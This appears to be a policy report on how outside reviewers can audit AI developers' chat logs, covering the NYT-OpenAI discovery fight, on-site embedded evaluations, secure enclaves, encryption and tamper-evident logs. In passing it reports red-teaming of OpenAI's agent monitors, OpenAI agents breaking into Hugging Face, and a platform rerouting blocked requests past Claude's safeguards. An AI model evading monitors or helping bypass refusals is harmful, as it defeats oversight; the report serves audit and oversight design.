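On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations. They predate a filter OpenAI installed to block the copying of copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that Wang left the details of the handover, including the privacy terms, to a confidential settlement conference.

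OpenAI had collected these chats to test how often its models copied text, and it had assembled and de-identified 78 million of them by June 2023. It called them unrepresentative and useless to the case. They are a poor basis for estimating the overall rate of copying, because they aren't a random sample of all use and include no chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. But they show how the model behaved without the filter, and a reviewer would need that information to work out how much a safeguard prevents.

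The discovery also raised doubts about what OpenAI had told the court. In May 2025 OpenAI said it had no feasible way to search its logs for the publishers' articles. The publishers say that an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, admitted under oath in April 2026 that the company could search large sets of logs. In July the Times and 16 other media organisations asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations, to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying, and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations.

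OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI does have a defence, because it disclosed in its 2025 brief that it could run simple searches on the last 30 days of chats, and said the difficulty lay in searching the whole archive for everything the publishers had written. Searching 78 million already prepared chats is a much smaller job than searching 60 billion compressed ones. But OpenAI didn't mention the 78 million in the brief. The key testimony is blacked out in the public copy of the motion, so outsiders can't tell how far Monaco contradicted the company.

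Wang doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion. Both sides have asked Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

### What a safety reviewer could borrow

A safety reviewer could use the same basic design. The sample would be random and include uneventful conversations, identifying details would be removed, access would be tightly controlled, and the reviewer would run the search. OpenAI's difficulties also suggest some simple precautions. The developer should copy the chosen conversations on the day it draws the sample, so that routine deletion can't remove them. The reviewer should test the redaction tool on a few thousand chats before the developer runs it on millions. The reviewer should also ask for a written description of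 every dataset. In May 2026, OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million chats had been available for over a year on a computer they were inspecting.

A voluntary reviewer doesn't have the court's powers. Even with those powers behind them, the publishers first asked for chat logs in mid-2024 and didn't get a usable sample until January 2026. By their count, the wider fight over evidence took at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings. They could put OpenAI's witness under oath twice and ask a judge to punish the company. If a developer tells a voluntary reviewer that a search is impossible, the reviewer can only accept that or walk away and say so publicly. Users would also have less protection, because a reviewer who leaked their chats would usually be breaking a contract rather than a court order.

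A lawsuit resolves only the questions that the parties dispute. If the 20 million chats resemble the invented month used earlier, about 30,000 of them mention suicide. The publishers' experts have no reason to assess ChatGPT's replies in those chats, and the protective order would probably stop them from publishing the results if they did. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the court unsealed internal OpenAI and Microsoft records in September 2026 and that more may follow. But the chats themselves will presumably stay sealed, so even if Stein rules on how often ChatGPT copies the news, other researchers won't be able to repeat the count.

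## Reading records on the developer's premises

The publishers' lawyers could read whole conversations because a judge could punish anyone who leaked them. A safety reviewer can't rely on a judge to prevent leaks, but can read the conversations at the developer's office and take home only the findings. Statistics agencies have let researchers work this way for decades. AI developers began admitting outside evaluators in 2026, but the evaluators came to examine models and internal agents, not users' chats.

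### How a visit could work

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical chatbot says that 9% of conversations mentioning suicide get a poor answer, and two clinicians want to check that figure. A random sample of 400 such conversations would be enough.

The developer first checks who the clinicians are and whether they have conflicts of interest. Both sides then sign an agreement on what the clinicians may read and publish. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest that such agreements should also protect evaluators, for example with a promise not to sue them over good-faith work. They also discuss a waiting period before evaluators may take a job with the developer or a competitor.

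Next, the developer lists the code number of every conversation that a deliberately broad filter links to suicide. The clinicians pick a sample of 400 using random numbers they brought with them, and the developer copies those conversations the same day.

The clinicians leave their phones outside and work on a company laptop with no internet connection, printer or working USB port. They see each exchange in full, with the user's approximate age and country but no account name or email address. Since no copy leaves the room, the developer can keep details it would have to cut from a transcript it sent out, such as the name of the Belgian pharmacist's drug. Data-protection law still applies, because reading a chat counts as using personal data wherever it happens.

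Each clinician judges all 400 conversations without consulting the other, which takes about 20 hours at three minutes per conversation. They then compare their answers and record how often they disagreed. Their notes stay on the laptop, which is a problem if the developer can read them and see where the inquiry is heading. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow, in which a third party holds the notes, as one option.

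Before any results leave the premises, somebody checks whether they could identify a user. The checker would approve "36 of 400 answers were poor." A result such as "The one poor answer in Luxembourg went to a 71-year-old" could identify someone, so the checker would merge Luxembourg with other countries. The checker should ideally not work for the developer, because an employee may be tempted to remove embarrassing results along with identifying ones. The clinicians then write their report, and the developer sees it before publication.

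### The Five Safes

Official statisticians have a standard framework for planning such visits, called the *Five Safes*. Staff at Britain's Office for National Statistics devised it in the early 2000s for researchers who needed confidential records about people and businesses. Many *research data centres*, the secure facilities where agencies let outsiders analyse such records, now use it.

| Rule | Question | In a research data centre | For a visit to read chats |
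|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | A panel approves each project | The visit tests a named safety claim |
| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Researchers take training and face penalties for breaches | The same, plus a check for conflicts of interest |
| Safe data | How much do the records reveal by themselves? | Staff remove names and unneeded columns | Staff remove account details, but the text still reveals a lot |
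| Safe settings | Could someone take the records away? | Researchers use a locked room or a restricted remote connection | The same |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Staff check every table, often requiring at least ten people per figure | Staff check counts, paraphrases and any quotations |

An agency can relax one rule if it tightens the others. Chats are hard to anonymise, because details such as being a pharmacist who conducts a choir can identify a user even after names are removed. Reviewers therefore have to accept strict rules on where they read the chats and what results they can take away. A safety reviewer's contract is also a much weaker deterrent than the penalty at a US Census Bureau centre, where a researcher who leaks confidential records can face five years in prison.

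A well-known study from such a centre shows why reviewers should ask for the original records. In 2009 the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow compared factories in China and India with American ones, using confidential American records under the Census Bureau's rules. They concluded that labour and capital were much better allocated in the United States. The Bureau had corrected answers in the American records that looked wrong. Martin Rotemberg and Kirk White, who worked at the Bureau, later compared the corrected records with the factories' original answers and found that the corrections had made measured efficiency several times higher.

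The corrections may well have been right, but researchers couldn't apply all of them to other countries' data, so part of the apparent American advantage may have come from the cleaning. A developer that removes duplicates, spam and "corrupted" chats before a visit could unintentionally change a misuse rate in the same way. Economists could discover the effect years later because the Bureau had kept both versions and let researchers return.

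### Secure environments under the Digital Services Act

Under the DSA, a regulator makes many of these decisions instead of the company. A 2025 EU regulation sets out how vetted researchers get data under Article 40. The national regulator decides the form of access, and can require a secure environment that logs what researchers do and stops them from copying records. Platforms must also publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers know what to ask for. Such a list would have helped the publishers suing OpenAI before they learned about the 78 million chats.

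Researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge, which makes it harder for a company to insist on secrecy. But it is unsettled whether these rules will cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Existing environments mostly hold less private material. For example, Meta's environment lets researchers analyse public posts from Facebook and Instagram.

### What AI developers have allowed

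By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Evaluators call work done with such access an *embedded assessment*.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an earlier visit to OpenAI, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how the company monitors its own AI agents. The two could read internal code, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several weaknesses. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and a separate account went to the public.

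The visit concerned agents doing OpenAI's own work, where user privacy matters much less. An agent's log might contain an engineer's name or a remark about a colleague, but engineers expect some supervision of their tools at work, whereas someone who tells a chatbot about a relapse expects privacy.

In another investigation that summer, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face attack. According to METR (2026), the two groups could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from their post.

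The terms of the other visits below come from METR's account of its first visit to Anthropic (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo and Transluce test how AI models behave.

| Visit | People and time | What they examine | Who gets the findings |
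|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring and security around internal agents | Anthropic got a 26-page report, and some METR staff a redacted one |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people | Models and safety practices, using internal tools | The public, after any redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Training, tests and internal use of models | The public, after any redactions |
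| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | Safety tests, and transcripts from training and testing | The public, after any redactions and without results on internal-only models; an OpenAI oversight committee gets everything |

No public account appears to describe an outside safety evaluator reading consumers' chats on a developer's premises. The outsiders known to have had access to such chats are the publishers' side in the copyright case and contractors who rate replies for OpenAI. Neither group was given access to test a safety claim. Charnock and colleagues come close to proposing such a review by suggesting that evaluators could look for misbehaviour in "internal and external traffic", since external traffic includes customers' conversations.

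A common scale for access would make it easier to see what each developer allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. At AL1, an evaluator can send requests to a model and gets minimal information about it. At AL2, the evaluator gets a limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information. At AL3, the evaluator has full access to the model and comprehensive information. An evaluator with AL3 access might still never see a real user's conversation. A similar scale for deployment data might start with aggregate counts, move up to conversations the developer selects, and end with samples the reviewer draws from the full log.

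The visitors have had less access than employees, even to internal systems, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such visits and that it expects to deepen the visits. Anthropic likewise acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled what evaluators should see or how to fund them.

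Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the physical setup, but AI developers invite their reviewers and can send them away, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

### Choosing the records, and reading enough of them

A developer can control the result of a visit by choosing which records the visitors see, and it may do this openly. Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, and Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The best remedy is for reviewers to draw their own samples. OpenAI has accepted a version of this for METR. Under OpenAI's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR's next assessment will include sampling records from OpenAI's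 largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), and METR will set its own priorities within that run.

Random sampling doesn't help if the developer has already filtered the list of conversations being sampled. Reviewers could test for this by opening ordinary accounts some weeks before the visit and holding 20 conversations that break the rules. On arrival, they would ask for those 20 by account and time. If the developer had removed half of all violating conversations from the list, the chance that all 20 were still there would be about one in a million. If it had removed only a tenth, the chance would be 12%, so reviewers would need more test conversations to detect filtering on that scale reliably. The method fails if the developer can recognise the test accounts.

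Unannounced visits would also make it harder for a developer to prepare the records beforehand. Charnock and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors and food-hygiene officers already make such visits, but that developers may need time to vet visitors and set up equipment. A developer could vet a pool of reviewers in advance and let them choose the day.

A bigger limitation is how little people can read. If each member of a team as large as Apollo's read one conversation a minute for the full four months, the team would read about 245,000. A sample of that size from the hypothetical month would probably contain none of the 25 violations that the classifier missed. But the same team could check the claim about suicide in a few days. Visits are therefore best for judging common behaviour that needs expert readers, and for examining cases that a risk score or another method has already found.

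Reviewers can bring a model to read the records first, as Transluce will bring some of its own tools to OpenAI, but they need time to check its work. During the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, there were so many records that the visitors had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that Charnock and colleagues describe as "often-unreliable". The investigation took six days instead of the planned two.

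### The reader as an intruder

Having reviewers read records in a locked room protects users from a leak, but the reviewers still see users' conversations, and Tran and colleagues' survey suggests that reviewers' good intentions won't reassure users much. The developer can reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers a redacted version first and revealing an age or a place only when they say why they need it. Reviewers could also skip conversations from places where they know people, but they might then miss errors that local knowledge would reveal. A Belgian clinician is more likely to recognise the pharmacist, but also more likely to notice that the chatbot gave her the wrong crisis line.

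Keeping the records on the developer's premises removes one serious risk, theft from the reviewer. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A small non-profit would be a much more attractive target if it held thousands of intimate chats.

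Some records should stay closed even to vetted readers. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in the United States, and safety reviewers have no general exemption. In a 2023 study led by David Thiel at Stanford, researchers searched for such images without having to look at them. Thiel checked LAION-5B, a huge list of links to images for training AI models, partly by comparing the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material. The study found 3,226 suspected cases, which outside bodies, including a Canadian child-protection centre, helped to confirm. A reviewer of a chatbot could similarly choose case numbers at random and have a body with legal authority check the developer's decisions in those cases. The reviewer could also compare the developer's count of its abuse reports with the number received by the US clearing house for such reports.

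### Getting the findings out

Reviewers may learn a great deal on site that they can't publish. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. This right is useful, but readers still don't learn what OpenAI withheld.

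Anthropic's terms for METR are better. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication but can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Those are good reasons to withhold the text of a successful attack on a safeguard, but they rarely justify withholding how often the safeguard failed.

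Reviewers can prevent much of this trouble by publishing an empty results table before they arrive. It would have spaces for the number of conversations read, poor answers found and records the developer withheld, and for how often the readers disagreed. The developer would agree in advance to the publication of those numbers, whatever they are, subject only to the privacy check. It could still ask for redactions in the rest of the report.

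Developers also want time to act on findings before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for assessors include time for fixes. Delaying publication makes sense for a weakness that attackers could use, but not for last month's rate of poor answers, because later fixes can't change that rate.

The hardest weakness to fix is that other researchers can't repeat the work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says repeatable tests matter alongside access. The developer could keep the sample in its secure environment and let a second team read it later, but that would mean keeping chats that users later delete. One compromise is to keep the sample for a fixed period, such as a year, remove any conversation a user deletes, and publish how many were removed.

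### Meta's 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to a more ambitious arrangement with outside academics. A team led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University would work with the company to study how Facebook and Instagram affect political attitudes. The academics took no pay from Meta, registered their plans in advance, and had the final say over the papers' content. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. For privacy reasons, Meta's researchers handled the raw data and ran the agreed analyses.

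The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who published his assessment in *Science* in 2023. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the project should be a model for others. He called the arrangement "independence by permission" because the academics had to rely on Meta's staff, who knew what data existed and how the systems worked, to learn what they could ask for.

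A later dispute illustrates his concern. In one experiment, the team showed some consenting users posts in chronological order instead of the usual algorithmic feed for three months, and found no significant effect on political polarisation. In 2024 another group of researchers pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm during the experiment, which reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. The comparison group therefore saw Facebook's normal feed for only part of the experiment, and the result may not apply to the algorithm people normally use.

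AI developers also change their models and safeguards often, sometimes within days of an incident. A reviewer who samples a month of chats therefore needs a dated list of those changes, which an observer in Wagner's position could check against the developer's internal records. Meta's project also placed de-identified data in an archive at the University of Michigan, where other researchers can apply to use it. Archiving chats this way would be much riskier than archiving survey answers and click counts. A reviewer could archive the judgements and the code but would have to leave the conversations with the developer.

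## Running a reviewer's analysis without showing the data

In Meta's election studies, the company's own researchers ran the academics' analyses because the academics couldn't handle the raw data. Software can run a reviewer's analysis of chat records in much the same way. The reviewer writes a program, and the developer's server runs it on the chats and returns only an agreed kind of answer, such as a count. Users lose less privacy than they would if reviewers visited the developer to read chats, because nobody outside the company reads them. However, the reviewer also can't see the chats that produced the answer.

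### OpenMined's system and its first two trials

OpenMined, a non-profit, makes free software for this called PySyft. An analysis takes five steps:

1. The data owner loads the real records onto its own server, along with *mock data*, which are invented records in the same format.
2. The researcher writes a program and tests it on the mock data.
3. The researcher submits the program and explains what question it answers.
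4. The owner reads both and approves or refuses the request.
5. If the owner approves, the server runs the program on the real records and releases the result, with noise for differential privacy if the owner requires it.

The first trial grew out of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and online services that formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. Its members wanted to let outsiders study whether recommendation algorithms promote extremist content. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, four outside researchers sent programs to LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion.

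LinkedIn's data had about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in a user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, which makes software for differential privacy. Dailymotion's data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*. None of these findings concerns extremist content. The project took about 14 months (September 2022 to November 2023), including the time OpenMined needed to build the software.

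The second trial, in 2024, involved Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. It didn't use a frontier model, although Beers and Toner discuss it under the heading "Evaluating Frontier Models". Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset in place of its secret test questions.

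With everyone on one call, the two sides took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the evaluation and run it. Moving the files and computing the answer took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner give a consistent but less precise figure of "under two hours". The trial showed that two organisations could jointly approve a program and enforce the agreement. Neither side had a real secret at stake, so lawyers would probably take much longer to agree on an evaluation involving private chats.

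### Enclaves and remote attestation

In the Christchurch trial, the researchers had to trust that the companies' servers ran the researchers' programs. The 2024 trial removed most of that need for trust by using a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the company operating the machine can't read it.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to make digital signatures, and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, the chip computes and signs a *hash* of the software inside, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The reviewer builds the same software from its public source code, computes its hash and compares the two. If they match, the reviewer knows which program is running on a machine in someone else's building.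 This procedure is called *remote attestation*.

Enclaves can also hide the reviewer's methods from the developer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes mutually private evaluations, in which the evaluator can't see the model, the developer can't see the test, and both learn only the result. The developer then can't train its model to behave well on that particular test. The same arrangement would stop a developer from adjusting its safeguards to suit a reviewer's classifier.

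Google DeepMind tried this with a real model in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts about weapons, self-harm and other hazards that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts. The report gives no scores for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure, not the model's safety. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined acknowledges that the 2024 trial missed the main milestone of protecting real secrets on both sides.

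A developer won't run a program it can't read if that program might copy data out. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting the hidden parts of a program use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside the enclave. But Gemini's software relied on proprietary functions that the team couldn't replace in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require.

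Even a perfect approved list wouldn't fully protect chats, because the answer itself can reveal private information. A hidden program could return 10,021 instead of 10,020 if a particular pharmacist had mentioned lithium. To guard against this, the developer would have to read the code that produces the answer or add noise to the answer.

The hardware can fail too. *Attestable Audits* (2025) cites several kinds of attack on enclaves and includes a way to revoke trust in an enclave when researchers find a new weakness. Trask and colleagues note that the protection assumes the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't collude. They put the extra computation at under 5%, so speed is less of a worry.

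### Computing on encrypted data

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without a special chip. The answer is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read it. Luo, Ma and colleagues used it in SealCall, a system for checking the actions of AI agents (*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, October 2026).

Suppose a company's AI agent is about to send an email, and the company wants an outside security firm to check the action without reading the email. The company's software turns the proposed action and its context into a list of numbers (256 in the version the researchers timed) and encrypts the list. The security firm's server compares the encrypted list with 16 encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted similarity scores. The company decrypts the scores and blocks the email if the highest exceeds a set threshold.

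SealCall had an F1 score of 0.840 on 1,252 agent actions from public datasets. F1 combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. SealCall wrongly blocked 11.2% of safe actions, and the published figures imply that it caught about 83% of unsafe ones. Encryption changed none of the decisions that Luo and colleagues compared with unencrypted ones.

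The errors came from the scoring method, and a standard statistical classifier given the same input reached 0.913. SealCall did particularly badly when the action stayed the same and only the user's permission changed. The researchers built 80 sets of four such cases, and SealCall didn't get all four right in any set.

Each encrypted check took 0.176 seconds, roughly 9,000 times as long as an unencrypted one (about 19 millionths of a second). Preparing the text brought the total to 0.663 seconds. At that speed, 100 million chats would take one computer about two years, or 100 computers about eight days. That is practical for an occasional review, but a language model does far more arithmetic than SealCall's comparison with 16 examples, so running one under encryption would take much longer.

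SealCall also gives the result to the wrong party for a safety review. The data owner holds the key, so the developer would decrypt the count and the reviewer would have to trust the developer to report it accurately. Luo and colleagues assume that the server doing the calculation is honest too, since a dishonest one could return a false score. For now, an enclave is the more practical choice for a reviewer.

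### A reviewer's classifier on every unflagged chat

In the hypothetical month of 100 million conversations, the developer's classifier missed 25 serious violations. A reviewer would have to read millions of chats to find a few of these, but a program can go through every chat. The reviewer could load their own classifier into an enclave, run it on every unflagged chat and receive only the number of chats it flags.

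Suppose the reviewer's classifier catches 80% of the missed violations and wrongly flags one harmless chat in 10,000. If there were 25 missed violations, it would return a count of about 10,020, of which 20 are real. If there were 1,200, the count would be about 10,960. To tell the two cases apart, the reviewer would again need to know the false-alarm rate precisely, here to within about 9% of its value. With SealCall's false-alarm rate, the count would be about 11 million in both cases.

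Counts are more useful for common behaviour. Of the month's 150,000 conversations that mention suicide, 9% got a poor answer. A classifier that catches 80% of the poor answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones would flag 11.75% of the conversations. If the reviewer knew only that the false-alarm rate was between 3% and 7%, the corrected estimate would be between 6.5% and 11.4%. That range is imprecise, but it is enough to refute a claim that fewer than 1% of the answers were poor.

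These calculations depend on error rates that the reviewer must have measured on other conversations. A classifier that works well on English test chats might miss relevant chats in Dutch or misclassify teenagers' slang, and the count would look just as exact. Mock data may not reveal these errors, because whoever writes the chats might not think to include the cases that cause them.

The best remedy is to have someone read the chats the classifier flagged, on the developer's premises. At a minute each, one person could read all 10,020 in about four weeks and would find the 20 real violations among them. The reviewer could also plant known violations beforehand to estimate how many the classifier misses. If it catches 80% of the planted ones, 20 confirmed violations suggest a total of about 25, although planted violations may be easier to catch than real ones. Checking a claim about recall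 this way requires both the program and the reader.

The developer can still refuse to run the program. Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's deployments so far, data owners could approve or deny every question. A developer could therefore approve questions about homework but refuse one about weapons. If it hosts the enclave, it could also switch it off partway through an analysis. Beers and Toner argue that companies can no longer use privacy as a conclusive excuse, and that laws should require them to answer important questions. They are right about simple counts, but OpenMined's deployments involved tables of posts and videos, which are easier to protect than intimate conversations. Without such a law, reviewers could at least insist on the right to publish every question the developer refused.

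Repeated questions also make differencing attacks possible. In the Christchurch trial, PySyft guarded against them by enforcing a privacy budget, but the data owner set the budget. A developer could therefore end an inquiry early by setting a small budget, without refusing any questions.

### When the code is right and the data is incomplete

An enclave can prove which program ran, but not that the developer loaded all the chats. Facebook once accidentally left about half of its American users, those with no detectable political leaning, out of data it gave to Social Science One, a project that supplied the company's data to academics. The dataset, released in February 2020, covered 38 million web links that had each been shared publicly more than 100 times (Price, 2020, *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*).

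Facebook announced the error in September 2021, nearly 19 months after releasing the data. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found it by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published on its most popular posts. Some researchers said they had lost months of work. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to a finished paper explaining that it described only half of American users.

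*Addendum to: Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data. The share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%, so the mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was. This suggests an honest error, which Facebook had good reason to find. The true share was lower still, about 2.5%. The dataset overstated it by excluding links with fewer public shares, since fake news is more likely to be shared publicly. This exclusion was documented, yet it distorted the result more than the hidden error did.

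Giglietto found the error because he had a second source. A reviewer's program should therefore also return some basic totals, such as the number of users per country, that can be compared with figures the developer publishes elsewhere. The user numbers OpenAI publishes under the Digital Services Act could serve this purpose, though they cover only ChatGPT's search function in the EU.

Developers could also make it harder to remove records later by publishing a *cryptographic commitment* to each day's log. This is a fingerprint of the chats that reveals nothing about them and that the developer can't later match to a different set of chats. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls these two properties hiding and binding. When a reviewer arrives months later, the program in the enclave recomputes the fingerprint from the chats it receives. If the developer has removed or changed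 any of them, the new fingerprint won't match the published one.

The usual method computes a hash for each chat, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. A developer can then prove, without showing the other chats, that a particular chat is in the log, such as one the reviewer planted. *Right to History* (2026) cites research in which such a proof took 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

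Users must still be able to delete their chats. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log for AI agents that stores hashes of sensitive details rather than the details in bulk. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for chatbots that replaces a deleted conversation's fingerprint with a dated deletion marker. A reviewer could count these markers to see how many conversations had been deleted, but couldn't learn what was in them. The user's device and the company's server both sign the record of the account, so the company can't secretly rewrite it. In a prototype, this added 0.9% to storage for 21 kilobytes of text.

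A developer that keeps a log's fingerprints on its own servers could replace them along with the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log the operator controls still requires trust in the operator. The developer should therefore send each fingerprint to an outside timestamping service the same day.

Even then, a commitment proves only that the log hasn't changed since the developer committed to it. If Facebook had committed to its research dataset, every check would have passed even though half of the American users were missing. To prevent this, Facebook would have had to commit to the raw records and let the researchers' code extract the data. A commitment also can't reveal chats the developer never recorded, such as those of business customers with zero retention. And a dishonest developer could add millions of invented harmless chats before publishing the fingerprint,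 which would lower the measured rate of misuse and still pass every check.

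## Reports of misuse and incidents

A reviewer without access to a developer's records can still read what the developer publishes about misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI publish *threat-intelligence reports*, which describe people caught misusing their models and what the companies did to stop them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of harm, including hacking, propaganda, fraud and weapons development. Such reports expose few ordinary users, because the developer chooses the cases and removes most identifying details. For the same reasons, they are weak evidence of how common misuse is or how much of it the developer catches.

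### From a blocked request to a case study

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Staff who reviewed the request noticed that the work would take place at a military research institute, although the application presented the researchers as civilians.

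That was enough for a full investigation, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its customers typed, and the platform's developer built a way to reroute requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. In September it published the case without naming the country or the institutions.

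Outsiders lose some information at every step:

| Step | What outsiders don't see | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Misuse that no classifier or tip-off picked up | The developer doesn't know about it either |
| Human review | Cases that staff dismissed | Privacy of people who may have done nothing wrong |
| Investigation | Full conversations, and much of the evidence about who was responsible | Victims' privacy, and the risk of showing attackers how to avoid detection |
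| Account ban | What the person did next on other services | The developer can't see it |
| Referral to police or other companies | What the recipients got and did with it | Active investigations |
| Publication | Names, and prompts that got past the safeguards | Suspects' rights, and the risk of teaching the method |

These reasons are mostly good. A banned user has not necessarily been convicted of a crime, and Anthropic says it isn't accusing the scientists in its biology cases of intending harm. Attackers' conversations can also contain their victims' data. One hacktivist used Claude to steal about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, so publishing the full transcripts could expose those people again.

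Developers apply these protections unevenly, though. In a case about Chinese-speaking hackers, Anthropic gives two students' province and department, and the company where one had interned, which is probably enough for their classmates to work out who they are.

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in each case, but the effect was limited in two of them. The chikungunya platform's operator was back within days, and its users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Banning the consultant's account didn't affect the finished system, which runs on local models. Anthropic reports both failures itself, and these admissions are more credible than its claims of success because a company has little reason to invent failures.

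### What an outsider can check

Readers can verify an unusual amount of OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026). The report describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copied from work published elsewhere. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Anyone can repeat that search or look up the institute's social media posts.

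Readers have to take OpenAI's word for the rest, including the claims that connect the campaign to its model: that ChatGPT wrote the posts, that the operators typed in Russian and that they used VPNs to hide their location.

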